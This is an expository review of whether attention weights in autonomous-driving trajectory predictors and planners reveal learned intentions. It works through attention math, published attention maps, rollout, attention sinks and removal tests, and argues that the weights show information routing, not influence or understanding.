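# Whether attention weights show what trajectory prediction models have learned about road users' intentions

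## How trajectory predictors work and what attention weights are

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds, based on where they have just been. Self-driving cars rely on these forecasts to avoid collisions. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), describes how a planning algorithm uses them to rule out routes that might end in a crash and pick a safe one.

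Most current forecasting models are neural networks that use attention, a mechanism that combines information from several inputs and gives each input a weight between 0 and 1. Researchers can easily print these weights and draw them over a picture of the street. In many papers, they do so and interpret a high weight as a sign that the model has identified which road user matters, or even what that road user is about to do. Whether the weights support this interpretation depends on what they are and on which of several different claims the reader wants to base on them.

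### The task and its error measures

A trajectory predictor takes the recent motion of the road users in a scene, usually with a map, and outputs one or more likely future paths. Some models, such as the one in *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025), do not use a map. The road user whose path the model forecasts is the target, and every other road user in its input is a neighbour. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the usual form of the task, in which the model receives lanes, crosswalks and recent positions and typically outputs six paths, each with a confidence score. On the Waymo motion prediction benchmark, a widely used collection of about 487,000 training scenes, the model receives 1.1 seconds of history and must predict the next 8 seconds. On the older Argoverse benchmark,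 it receives 2 seconds of history and must predict the next 3.

Models output several paths because the same past can lead to different futures. A car in a lane marked for going straight or turning left may do either, and a single forecast halfway between the two would be a path no driver takes.

Four measures of error recur in this literature.

- Minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the average distance in metres, over all time steps, between the true path and the closest of the predicted paths.
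- Minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance between the true endpoint and the closest predicted endpoint.
- Miss rate is the share of targets for which no predicted endpoint lands near the true one, where "near" means within 2 metres on Argoverse 2 and inside a rectangle whose size depends on the target's speed on Waymo.
- Negative log-likelihood is −log q(true path), where q is the probability distribution the model predicted, so it rises as the model gives less probability to what really happened.

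Evaluations also differ in how they choose the "closest" path. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) uses the best-fitting path, while the evaluation of the map-free model uses the path with the best endpoint and reports its average error. Both methods are lenient because they score only the closest path. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) instead reports the average error over 20 predicted paths, on the grounds that nobody in real traffic knows in advance which path will be closest.

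Improving a model's score on one measure can also worsen it on another. Knoche and colleagues drew two sets of six paths from one trained network. The set chosen for distance had a minFDE of 1.03 metres and a miss rate of 12.0%, and the set chosen for coverage had 1.33 metres and 9.0%. If an experimenter judges a neighbour's importance by how much the error changes, the result can therefore depend on which error measure they picked. All four measures compare a forecast with what happened, so a model can score well on them for reasons unrelated to the neighbours, for instance because the target carried on as before.

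### From past positions to future paths

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) describes a three-stage scheme that fits most predictors. In an example scene, a car approaches a crossing, a cyclist rolls towards the same crossing from the side, and a van is parked at the kerb. The car is the target.

A history encoder first turns each road user's recent positions into a hidden state, the vector of numbers that a network holds for one input at one layer. An interaction encoder then combines the car's hidden state with those of the cyclist and the van into a summary of the surroundings. Finally, a decoder takes the car's own history and this summary and outputs the possible paths.

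The decoder in this scheme receives the car's history separately from the summary of the neighbours. Nothing in the design forces it to use that summary, so a network can learn to forecast from the car's momentum alone.

Early interaction encoders pooled the neighbours' vectors by taking their average or maximum. A plain average weights the van and the cyclist equally. Attention uses a weighted average instead, with weights that the network computes for each scene.

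### The attention formula in one scene

The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built it for machine translation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T/√d)V

To update the car's hidden state, the network multiplies that state by a learned matrix to get a vector called the query. It also multiplies the hidden state of every input (here the car itself, the cyclist and the van) by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value for each. Q, K and V are the matrices formed by stacking the queries, keys and values. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what another position offers, and the value as the content passed between them. These descriptions make the terms easier to remember, but training shapes all three vectors only through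 their effect on the final loss, so a key need not correspond to any property a person would name.

The network next takes the dot product of the car's query with each key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides the result by √d, where d is the number of entries in the key, because dot products tend to grow with the number of entries and very large ones leave almost no signal to train on. Suppose, for illustration, that the results are 1 for the car itself, 2 for the cyclist and 0 for the van. Softmax raises e to each of these, giving 2.72, 7.39 and 1, and divides each by the total to get 0.24 for the car, 0.67 for the cyclist and 0.09 for the van. These are the attention weights, which always add up to 1. The car's update is then 0.24 times its own value, plus 0.67 times the cyclist's value, plus 0.09 times the van's.

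One such computation, with its own three matrices, is called a head. Another head in the same network might give the van 0.8. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side, joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by a further matrix. A layer consists of these steps followed by a small network that processes each vector separately, and the next layer starts from the resulting vectors. Their original encoder had six layers. In a predictor of that size, the car would give the cyclist 48 separate weights, one for each head in each layer. A picture with a single line from car to cyclist shows either one of these weights or some combination of them. An attention score is one number per neighbour, made by averaging or otherwise combining the weights.

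*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (Messaoud, Deo and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that lays a grid of 28 by 28 cells over the area around the target, reaching 40 metres ahead, 10 behind and 25 to either side. Each cell holds map features and, if a neighbour is there, the encoding of that neighbour's motion. The target's hidden state supplies the query, and the cells supply the keys and values. Each of the model's 16 heads feeds its own predicted path. Each weight therefore applies to a patch of road together with any road user on it, so a high weight at the crossing does not by itself show whether the cyclist or the crossing markings produced it.

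### Attention over neighbours, moments and map

The inputs to an attention step need not be road users. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of attention, three of which matter most here. Each kind computes a new hidden state in almost the same way, as a sum of other hidden states multiplied by their weights, but the weights apply to different things.

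Attention over time steps assigns weights to past moments, so the car's update might depend heavily on the moment half a second ago when it began to brake. Attention over neighbours assigns weights to the cyclist and the van, and attention over map elements assigns them to the crosswalk, lane markings or traffic signs. Only the weights over neighbours are directly about other road users, so anyone publishing an attention map needs to make clear which kind of weight it shows.

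Some designs combine attention across time with attention across road users. *AgentFormer* (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) puts every road user at every time step into one long sequence. Three road users with eleven past positions each make 33 inputs, so the cyclist alone has eleven weights per head. The model uses one set of queries and keys to compare a road user with its own past, and a different set to compare it with someone else's. It can also apply a distance rule that sets the weight between far-apart road users to zero. The designers chose that rule, so those zeros don't show anything the network learned.

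*Wayformer* (2022) takes in the target's history, a fixed number of its closest neighbours, nearby road segments and traffic lights. One version gives each type of input its own attention encoder, and another puts them all into a single encoder. In the single encoder, a cyclist shares a total attention weight of 1 with lane segments and traffic lights, so a weight of 0.1 may be high there but low in the version with separate encoders.

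### Three claims that one map may support

Suppose the predictor in the earlier example forecasts that the car will slow down, and a figure shows the weight of 0.67 as a thick line between the car and the cyclist. A reader could draw at least three conclusions from that line.

The most modest claim, a routing claim, is that information passed from the cyclist's vector into the car's at a particular head and layer. The weights themselves are the evidence, because the network multiplied the values by them. A reader only needs to know which head, layer and kind of attention the figure shows.

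An influence claim holds that the cyclist changed the forecast, where influence means how much the model's output changes when someone removes or alters a neighbour. This is a stronger claim than saying that information about the cyclist entered the car's hidden state at one layer, because later computation may discard that information, and the car's own braking may have been enough to produce the same forecast. A neighbour's weight can also differ from its influence for mathematical reasons. Evidence of influence has to come from a comparison, such as a removal test, in which the experimenter runs the model with and without the cyclist and measures the difference in the output. Makansi and colleagues ran a version of this test by cutting the links between target and neighbours. They found that well-known predictors, whose designers had credited them with reasoning about interactions, made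 no use of the neighbours on standard datasets.

A still stronger claim is that the model represents what the cyclist intends to do. Yuan and colleagues describe intent as something "unobserved by the system", such as turning left or right, that governs the future path. Showing that the cyclist influences the prediction does not establish that the model represents this intent. If a network had learned to predict that a car will slow whenever a moving object is near its path, removing the cyclist would change the prediction, even though the network represented nothing about whether the cyclist meant to cross or stop.

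A predictor that receives only positions and a map will compute identical hidden states for two cyclists with identical tracks in identical surroundings, even if their intentions differ. Its hidden states can therefore encode at most a well-founded estimate of a cyclist's intention. To show that they do, a researcher would need to find that estimate in the hidden states, show that it adds information beyond the cyclist's present position and speed, and then change it and check that the forecast changes to match. Probes and related tools are suited to these tests.

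The word "intent" appears in this literature long before anyone has produced such evidence. Messaoud and colleagues write that each head weights the scene conditioned on the agent's intent. Here the agent is the target, and "intent" is in practice a label for one of the model's 16 output paths. Training rewards whichever path comes closest to the one actually taken, without any record of what the driver meant to do. The label may be apt, but it was assigned as part of the design, and training provides no independent check on it.

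The three claims do not always imply one another. A neighbour can change the forecast through an attention head that the figure leaves out, and a hidden state can contain information that predicts intention well but that the decoder doesn't use. Each claim therefore needs its own test, and saying that the model brakes *because* it has understood the cyclist requires evidence of both influence and intention.

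Papers often describe routing in words that imply influence or understanding. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". After inspecting attention patterns from their translation models, they added that individual heads clearly learn different tasks, and that many appear to behave in ways related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Wang and colleagues define the weight as capturing one agent's "effect" on another, although it measures routing. *VISTA* (2025), which forecasts the paths of pedestrians, goes much further. It describes a scene in which the weights shift over time towards a particular pedestrian, and concludes that the model "has identified" that person as the only one on a plausible collision course. The weights show a shift in routing, but the judgement about a collision course comes from a person looking at the scene.

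Researchers who study language models call an explanation plausible if it resembles human reasoning, and faithful if it matches what drives the model's output. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) notes that attention maps are not guaranteed to be either. A map that highlights the cyclist is plausible, but inspecting it more closely will not show whether it is faithful.

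### Why planners appear in the evidence

Several of the most direct tests of attention in driving models have used planners. A planner outputs the future path of the vehicle it controls, while a predictor forecasts the paths of other road users. Both may take in the same road users and map, and use attention to combine them. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) describes a growing trend towards systems, such as UniAD and VAD, that train prediction and planning together. Planners are also convenient to test, because an experimenter can remove a cyclist from the scene and see whether the car still brakes.

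Planning and prediction differ in ways that bear on the three claims, though. A planner normally receives its own route, whereas a predictor has to infer the target's destination, which is much of its task. Information about neighbours also matters more to a planner's performance, because a planner that ignores the cyclist may cause a collision. A predictor that ignores the cyclist may lose very little accuracy, since the car's driver has usually begun to react already and the reaction shows in the car's recent motion.

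Predictors and planners are also tested differently. Wang and colleagues point out that prediction benchmarks usually score a model in isolation against recorded traffic, which its output cannot affect. A planner can run in a simulator where its choices change what happens next. So if high weights in a planner turn out to mark the road users that change its path, that is good evidence about planners with that design. For predictors, it is a reason to run the same test but to be cautious about the result, because a predictor can do well with far less information about neighbouring road users.

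## What published attention maps show

Papers that treat attention as a sign of understanding usually rely on a figure as evidence. The figure shows a traffic scene from above and marks higher weights with larger circles, thicker lines or darker colours. The text then explains why it makes sense for a particular road user to have the highest weight.

### People in a crowd

In *Social Attention*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) asked which people pedestrians attend to when walking through a crowd. Their model gives a weight to every other pedestrian in the scene, however far away, whereas earlier predictors assumed that only people within a fixed neighbourhood matter. To show why distant people can matter, the paper describes two people at opposite ends of a long hallway. If one starts running, the other adjusts course well before the runner comes close.

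Vemula and colleagues' model had an average error of 0.30 metres on five recorded crowd datasets with 1,536 pedestrians in total. A rival model with a fixed neighbourhood had an error of 0.37 metres, and a network that ignored other people had an error of 0.39 metres. The researchers then drew their model's attention weights for six scenes and judged each scene by eye, but they gave no rule for choosing the scenes.

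The researchers counted three scenes as successes. In one, a moving pedestrian close to the target had the highest weight. In another, a moving pedestrian further away had a higher weight than people standing nearby. In the third, everyone moving had the same weight, which the researchers thought right because they were all too far away to matter. They counted the other three scenes as failures. Two had high weights on distant people who could not have affected the target, one of whom was standing still. The last had equal weights on three moving pedestrians although one "clearly" mattered more. The researchers thus relied only on their own view of the scene when they judged equal weights a success in one case and a failure in another. Still, few later papers show as many failures as successes.

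The attention formula also affects these maps. The weights cover only the neighbours and must add up to 1, so they cannot all be zero, even when no neighbour matters. The formula multiplies each dot product by the number of neighbours before applying softmax. If two neighbours' dot products differ by 0.5, the difference becomes 1 in a scene with two neighbours, and one gets 2.7 times the other's weight. With ten neighbours, the difference becomes 5 and the ratio is 148. Weights that concentrate on a few people in a dense crowd may therefore be partly due to this multiplication as well as to what the network learned.

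The paper describes the weights as each pedestrian's relative importance for another's motion, which is a claim about influence. Its original question goes further because it is about what people pay attention to. Answering it would require evidence that the network uses neighbours the way people do, but the paper does not compare the weights with any measurement of human attention.

### Ahead, near and recent

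For two scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, Messaoud and colleagues plotted the five most probable paths and, for each path, a map of the weights from the attention head used to predict it. The maps for driving straight on had high weights on the road ahead and on leading vehicles, and these weights were further away when the predicted speed was higher. One map for a left turn had high weights on oncoming vehicles that were turning right, and two other turning maps had high weights on pedestrians at crosswalks. The researchers concluded that the heads pick out road users who could interact with the target during that manoeuvre. This conclusion moves from a claim about routing towards one about influence. They also reported a failure in which the model ignored the direction of traffic for a right turn.

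They then averaged the maps for four manoeuvres over the whole test set, so the results no longer depend on their choice of two scenes. On average, the weights fell on leading vehicles, other road users and map cells in the direction of the manoeuvre. The shape of the input explains part of this. Because the grid extends much further ahead of the target than behind it, a network that spread its weights evenly would still put 80% of them ahead. Because each head feeds only one path, a head that usually produces left turns could also learn to weight cells ahead and to the left more heavily, whatever the vehicles there were about to do.

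Yuan and colleagues plotted AgentFormer's attention weights for a single predicted position, across every road user and time step. In their pedestrian examples, the target's own track had more weight than other people's, recent steps more than older ones, and near neighbours more than distant ones. The model's distance cutoff explains little of the preference for near neighbours, because it was set at 100, presumably in metres, which would exclude few people in these scenes. That preference is therefore probably learned.

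In one driving scene, the researchers also noticed high weights on the moments when adjacent road users turned. They wrote that the model spreads weight over the target's own past to reason about its dynamics. The figure shows this spread, but the purpose is their interpretation.

In *ProphNet*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2023) found more attention weight on road users in front of the target and beside it than on those behind. Among road segments, the ones ahead had the most weight. They called this distribution "reasonably alike how humans attend" at an intersection, though they collected no data on human attention. ProphNet's input makes the pattern easy to learn, because a preprocessing step moves the target to the origin and rotates the scene so that the target faces along the x-axis. Neighbours ahead then have positive x-coordinates, so the network can tell front from back by the sign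 of that coordinate.

### From a high weight to a reason

Two more recent papers use attention to explain a particular forecast. *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (Demmler, Tamke and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that links road users and lane segments in one network. A figure in the paper shows a car waiting for two pedestrians to cross. In the model's most confident forecast, the car pulls away slowly once they have cleared the road, as it did in reality. The slower pedestrian, who was directly in the car's path, had the highest attention weight, which Demmler, Tamke and colleagues interpret as "indicating that the pedestrian is considered in our prediction".

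That is an influence claim, and it could be true. But the forecast could also come from the car's own track, since a car that has been standing still often moves off slowly. Demmler and colleagues did not test the claim by removing the pedestrian.

They did retrain the model without any direct links between road users. Its benchmark error, which is the endpoint distance plus a penalty for low confidence, rose from 2.23 to 2.27, less than 2%. This is weak evidence about the scene in the figure, because the error is averaged over thousands of scenes and information about neighbours could still pass through the lane segments. But it shows that a model can assign attention weights between road users in every scene even when those links add little to its average accuracy.

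Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *GContextFormer*, make the boldest claims. Their model predicts vehicle paths near highway ramps without a map, and they plotted its attention weights, averaged over heads, for one ramp scene. They write that the weights let a reader see which neighbour "drove the prediction". The vehicle directly ahead had the highest weight, followed by a faster vehicle in the lane to the left, then the vehicles directly behind, behind to the left, and behind to the right. They say this order reflects "sophisticated interaction priority understanding".

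The fifth vehicle is a problem for that reading, because the paper describes it as gradually merging into the target's lane, and many drivers would watch such a vehicle closely. In a second set of weights from the same scene, the second and fifth vehicles fall to almost zero. Chen and colleagues say the model correctly filtered out vehicles with no geometric bearing on the target. Since the paper interprets both a high rank for the left-lane vehicle in one map and a weight near zero for it in the other as understanding, neither result supports that interpretation.

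Here too, "intention" is a label the researchers chose. They grouped recorded future paths into clusters by shape, and their "intention prior" summarizes how well those clusters fit the scene.

### The same pictures from distance and direction

The attention maps in these papers show similar patterns, with high weights on road users who are near or ahead, on recent moments and on the target's own track. These weights are to be expected whether the network understands the scene or has learned a crude rule about position.

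A crude version of the rule uses only each neighbour's distance d in metres and the angle φ between the direction the target faces and the direction to the neighbour. Each neighbour's score is cos φ − d/20, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The cosine is 1 for a neighbour straight ahead and −1 for one straight behind. The table applies this rule to five vehicles placed like those in the GContextFormer scene, with distances and angles invented for illustration.

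| Neighbour | Distance | Angle | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly ahead | 20 m | 0° | 0.00 | 0.492 |
| Ahead in the left lane | 25 m | 30° | −0.38 | 0.335 |
| Directly behind | 15 m | 180° | −1.75 | 0.085 |
| Behind, to the left | 25 m | 160° | −2.19 | 0.055 |
| Behind, to the right | 35 m | 165° | −2.72 | 0.033 |

The rule gives the same order as the published map, and it contains nothing about merging, yielding or any other intention. It also puts the most weight on a pedestrian standing just in front of a waiting car, as in the scene from Demmler and colleagues. It ranks vehicles in front above those beside or behind, as in ProphNet. If φ is measured from the direction of the predicted path, the rule gives more weight to whatever lies along each manoeuvre, as in the maps from Messaoud and colleagues. Adding a term that lowers the score of older positions would reproduce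 the higher weights AgentFormer gives to recent steps.

Two of the published observations would require a more complex rule. In *Social Attention*, a distant walker received more weight than people standing nearby, so the rule would have to include the neighbour's speed. The rule would also need a term for changes in direction to explain AgentFormer's high weights on turning points. Speed and changes in direction are still properties of visible motion. The published maps therefore do not show whether a network uses such a rule or has estimated what each road user intends.

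### What a more informative map would need

Evidence that attention weights reflect intention rather than position would have to come from matched scenes. Suppose two cyclists are the same distance from a crossing, in the same direction and at the same speed, but one has been braking for the past second and the other accelerating. If the weights differed consistently between many such pairs, position and current speed could not explain the difference.

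Even then, the map would show only that the network responds to evidence about intention. A network could give the cyclist a weight of 0.67 whether it predicts that the cyclist will stop or ride on. Anything the network has encoded about the cyclist's plans would be in the value vectors, which an attention map does not display.

Ordinary controls would help with the more modest claims, and most of these papers lack them.

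- A random sample of scenes would show how often the pattern occurs. Of the six papers, only the one by Messaoud and colleagues reports an average over a test set.
- The same plot from an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the pattern comes from the input area, the distance limits and the formula.
- A distance baseline would show how well a ranking by distance alone matches the ranking by attention. Only the remaining differences could be evidence of something more.
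- Observers could name the important road user before they see the weights, which would stop them from fitting the explanation to the result.

Some researchers do compare attention with an outside standard, including in work on the planner PlanT and the predictor SMEMO. An early example is *NetTraj* (Liang and Zhao, 2021), which predicts taxi routes across a whole city, so its attention weights apply to intersections and past road segments instead of neighbouring road users. For two routes in Shanghai, Liang and Zhao placed the attention map beside a map of how often vehicles moved from each intersection to the next. Most of the connections with high weights were also common turns. The match is informative because the turn frequencies come from outside the network. It also suggests that the model may simply have learned which turns are common, which does not require knowing where a particular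 driver is going.

Liang and Zhao also found higher weights on the most recent road segments, and they had separate evidence that recent segments matter. With only the last two segments as input, the model predicted 62.8% of future segments correctly, compared with 65.8% with ten. But when they removed both attention mechanisms and retrained the model, it still predicted 65.2% correctly, so the mechanisms behind these orderly maps contributed little to the forecasts.

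Papers still commonly include attention maps. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has one in its opening figure. The paper describes DriveSTA, a planner that generates 64 candidate paths and selects the best. The attention comes from the planner's video component, which learns by predicting hidden parts of camera recordings. The planning losses do not change that component's encoder. If the map shows weights inside the encoder, they reflect what helps to predict video, and the planner may or may not rely on the same things. To avoid misleading readers, a caption could describe such a map as a record of where one step of the network took information from, without making claims about what caused the chosen path.

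### Attention as a measure of importance in training

In *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) used attention weights for a practical purpose, where success or failure could be measured. Training normally counts an error about a pedestrian behind the car as heavily as an error about one stepping into the road. The researchers wanted errors to count for more when they would change how the car drives, and they tried two ways of measuring that effect.

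The first method trained a network to imitate the car's planner and weighted each pedestrian's prediction error by the attention the network gave that pedestrian, averaged over heads. McAllister and colleagues reasoned that because information about pedestrians could reach the imitated plan only through attention, pedestrians who caused larger reactions would receive larger weights.

The second method measured influence. For each pedestrian, they replaced the recorded path with ten alternatives sampled from the predictor, one at a time, and left everyone else's path unchanged. The error weight was the largest resulting change in the car's controls:

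wₙ = maxₖ ‖u − ûₙ,ₖ‖₁

Here u is the control output with all the recorded paths, and ûₙ,ₖ is the output when pedestrian n follows alternative k.

The trained predictors were tested in a simulator, on a 200-metre stretch of road where pedestrians sometimes crossed in front of the car. Over 100 runs, weighting by attention reduced collisions from 11 to 9, and weighting by the change in controls reduced them to 1. Chance could easily produce a drop of two collisions in 100 runs, but not a drop of ten.

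The two methods used different underlying predictors, and the cars with the attention-based predictor drove about 50% faster, so the 9 and the 1 are not directly comparable. It is fairer to compare each method with its own unweighted version, which drove at a similar speed. In that comparison, the direct measure of influence clearly made the car safer, but the experiment gives no firm evidence that attention weights did.

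## Why an attention weight can differ from an influence

Five properties of the attention calculation can make a neighbour's weight differ from its influence. How much each one matters depends on the model's design.

### Weights and the vectors they multiply

An attention head updates a car's hidden state by multiplying each neighbour's value vector by an attention weight and adding the results. A neighbour with a large weight therefore adds little if its value vector is short.

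| Neighbour | Weight | Length of value vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Cyclist | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Pedestrian on the pavement | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

An attention map would highlight the van, but the cyclist adds five times as much to the car's hidden state.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in BERT, a language model. Using 992 passages from Wikipedia, they compared each weight with the length of the vector that the input adds after weighting. BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator, a marker between paragraphs with no meaning of its own. But the separator's vectors before weighting tended to be short where its weights were large (rank correlation −0.69), so it added little.

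For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The lengths of the vectors typically varied by about 22% around their average, which is too little to produce many reversals as sharp as the one in the table. In the head with the most variation, though, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. BERT had shorter vectors for common words, while its weights were unrelated to how common a word was. A trajectory predictor might similarly have shorter vectors for parked cars, since they appear in many city scenes and seldom matter, but that is a conjecture.

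*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) criticises earlier interpretations of attention for ignoring the lengths of value vectors. Including the lengths still doesn't measure influence, because the vectors' directions also matter. A cyclist's vector and a van's vector partly cancel if they point in opposite directions. The decoder's output also may not depend on the direction of either vector.

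### Weights that have to add up to one

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between dot products. In the earlier scene, dot products of 1 for the car, 2 for the cyclist and 0 for the van gave the cyclist a weight of 0.67. Dot products of −9, −8 and −10 would give exactly the same weights. The cyclist may therefore match the car's query well, or just less badly than the others do. If a parked car is the only input, its weight is 1 whatever its dot product is.

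A softmax attention head must distribute all its weight even when none of the inputs is useful. Researchers call an input that collects such weight an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) analyses a task in which a model must act only when a trigger appears. It proves that a one-layer softmax model can solve this task with almost no error only if it puts nearly all its weight on one fixed input whenever the trigger is absent. A model that replaces softmax with a function whose outputs can all be zero solves the same task without a sink.

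According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a sink of this kind learns a value vector of almost zero length, so it adds almost nothing. The paper also describes sinks with value vectors of normal length, which send the same information to every other input. A sink with a large weight can therefore be adding almost nothing or sending the same information everywhere, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

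The weights must add up to 1, so removing one neighbour changes the weights of the others. If the van in the table is removed, the cyclist's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.75 and the cyclist's product rises from 0.60 to 1.50. Neither the van's weight nor its product, which is only 0.12, measures this effect.

Some trajectory predictors do not use softmax. *Importance is in your attention*, by Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues, studies one called LaneGCN, in which a small network computes a vector for each neighbour and the model adds these vectors. When no neighbour is relevant, all the vectors can be close to zero. A figure that rescales their sizes to add up to 1 would hide this.

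### Layers that mix road users

Each road user enters the attention layers as one vector, called a token. After the first layer, the token labelled "bus" may contain more information about a cyclist than about the bus.

Suppose the target car is following a bus, and a slow cyclist is riding in front of the bus. In layer 1, the bus token takes 0.2 of its update from itself and 0.8 from the cyclist, while the car and the cyclist each attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the car takes 0.2 from itself and 0.8 from the bus token. A map of the car's attention in the last layer shows 0.8 for the bus and 0 for the cyclist.

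Multiplying the weights along each path through the layers, then adding the results for each road user, traces information back to the original road users. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) sets out this calculation step by step. The bus's share is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the cyclist's is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the car's own is 0.2. By this calculation, the cyclist is the main source, although the last layer gave the cyclist no weight.

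This product leaves out an important part of the network. In most transformers, each layer adds its result to the token's previous vector instead of replacing it. This shortcut is the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout to account for it. If W is a layer's matrix of attention weights and V holds its input vectors, the output is roughly V + WV = (I + W)V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving I + W makes each row add up to 1 again, so rollout uses

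A = 0.5W + 0.5I

for each layer and multiplies the results. In layer 1 of the example, the bus token now keeps 0.6 of itself and takes 0.4 from the cyclist. In layer 2, the car keeps 0.6 and takes 0.4 from the bus token. The bus ends with 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the cyclist with 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the bus is ahead again.

Rollout's weight of one half is a convention. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, writes the general form as (1 − α)I + αA, where A is now the plain attention matrix. Setting α to 1 gives the plain product, and setting it to ½ gives rollout. In the bus example, the bus's share is 0.8α(1 − 0.8α) and the cyclist's is 0.64α². The two are equal at α = 0.625, with the cyclist ranked first above that value and the bus below it. The right α depends on the lengths of the old vector and the update, so the attention weights do not determine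 it. Rola notes that one family of image models learns its own multipliers for the two branches, so its true share need not be one half.

Rollout can match influence much better than raw attention weights do, but not reliably. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on a six-layer network that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They measured each word's influence by replacing it with a marker for an unknown word and recording how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between raw weights and influence was 0.69 in the first layer, where each token still represents one word, but only 0.10 in the second. In the last layer, it was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. They also tested a larger model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, this time measuring influence with gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each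 input). The last-layer correlations there were only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that rollout omits the value and output matrices, the rescaling of vectors between steps, and the small network in each layer that processes each token separately. They use rollout to describe how attention spreads information, and say explicitly that it is not a causal explanation.

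Each row of the rollout matrix holds the shares for one receiving token, and the rows can become nearly identical. In transformers trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, the rows grew more alike with depth. If this happened in a driving model, rollout would rank the neighbours in almost the same order for every target in the scene, even for targets on opposite sides of a junction.

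### Four ways to compute an attention score

Researchers combine a neighbour's many weights into one attention score in several ways. In the definitions below, A(l,h) is the weight the target gives to a neighbour in head h of layer l, and the model has L layers with H heads each.

- The last-layer score is the average over heads in the final layer, (1/H) Σₕ A(L,h).
- The sum score adds the weights from all heads and layers, Σₗ Σₕ A(l,h).
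- The rollout score averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix, multiplies the layers together, and takes the entry for the target and the neighbour.
- The value-norm score is the length of the vector that the neighbour adds, ‖A(l,h) f(x)‖, where f(x) is the neighbour's value vector after the head's output matrix.

With one head per layer, the bus example gives the following scores. The value-norm score is missing because it requires value vectors, which the example does not specify.

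| Method | Car itself | Bus | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Plain product of layers | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Rollout | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The sum score includes layer 1 but still misses the cyclist, because it only adds weights that run directly from the car.

*Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) applies the last-layer, sum and rollout scores to PlanT 2.0, a planner with eight layers of eight heads. PlanT 2.0 has 8 output tokens for positions at fixed times and 20 for points along its path. Each output token has its own weights, so researchers must also choose which tokens to include. The paper adds up the scores for the two time-based tokens that set the vehicle's speed and for all 20 path tokens.

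Hazard and colleagues applied a value-norm score to LaneGCN. Since LaneGCN has no softmax weights, they used the length of the whole vector that each neighbour adds. For models with several attention layers, they considered the score's average across layers, its maximum and its value in the last layer. Removal tests have since measured how well such scores match influence.

### The target's own track

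A car's recent motion can determine its forecast without passing through attention. The residual connection adds the car's previous hidden state, which already encodes its speed and braking, to the attention update. If the hidden state has length 10 and the update has length 0.5, the update is only 5% as long as the hidden state, even if a cyclist with a weight of 0.9 dominates the attention map.

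Similarly, LaneGCN transforms the target's own features separately and then adds the neighbours' vectors. A value-norm score compares those neighbours with one another but not with the target's own features.

The target's own track had the most weight in the attention maps from Yuan and colleagues. In a transformer with residual connections, the track also contributes through those connections, which attention maps leave out. The maps can therefore understate how much a model relies on the target's own motion.

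McAllister and colleagues took their attention weights from a predictor that did not mix pedestrians' tokens, because it had no attention between pedestrians. In this special case, a pedestrian with almost no weight has almost no effect, unless the value vector is unusually long. A pedestrian with a large weight may also have little effect, because the value vector may be short or the car's own state may outweigh the whole update.

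### Different weights with the same output

Two different sets of attention weights can produce the same update. Suppose the value vectors are (1, 0) for a cyclist, (0, 1) for a pedestrian and (0.5, 0.5) for a van. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 produce the update (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. An attention map would highlight the cyclist and the pedestrian in the first case and only the van in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same numbers in both.

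*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that a head's output does not determine its attention weights when the head has more inputs than its vectors have entries. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) showed that the weights are identifiable when there are no more inputs than entries in a value vector. That result cannot cover identical value vectors. If two parked cars have the same value vector, any split of their combined weight between them gives the same output.

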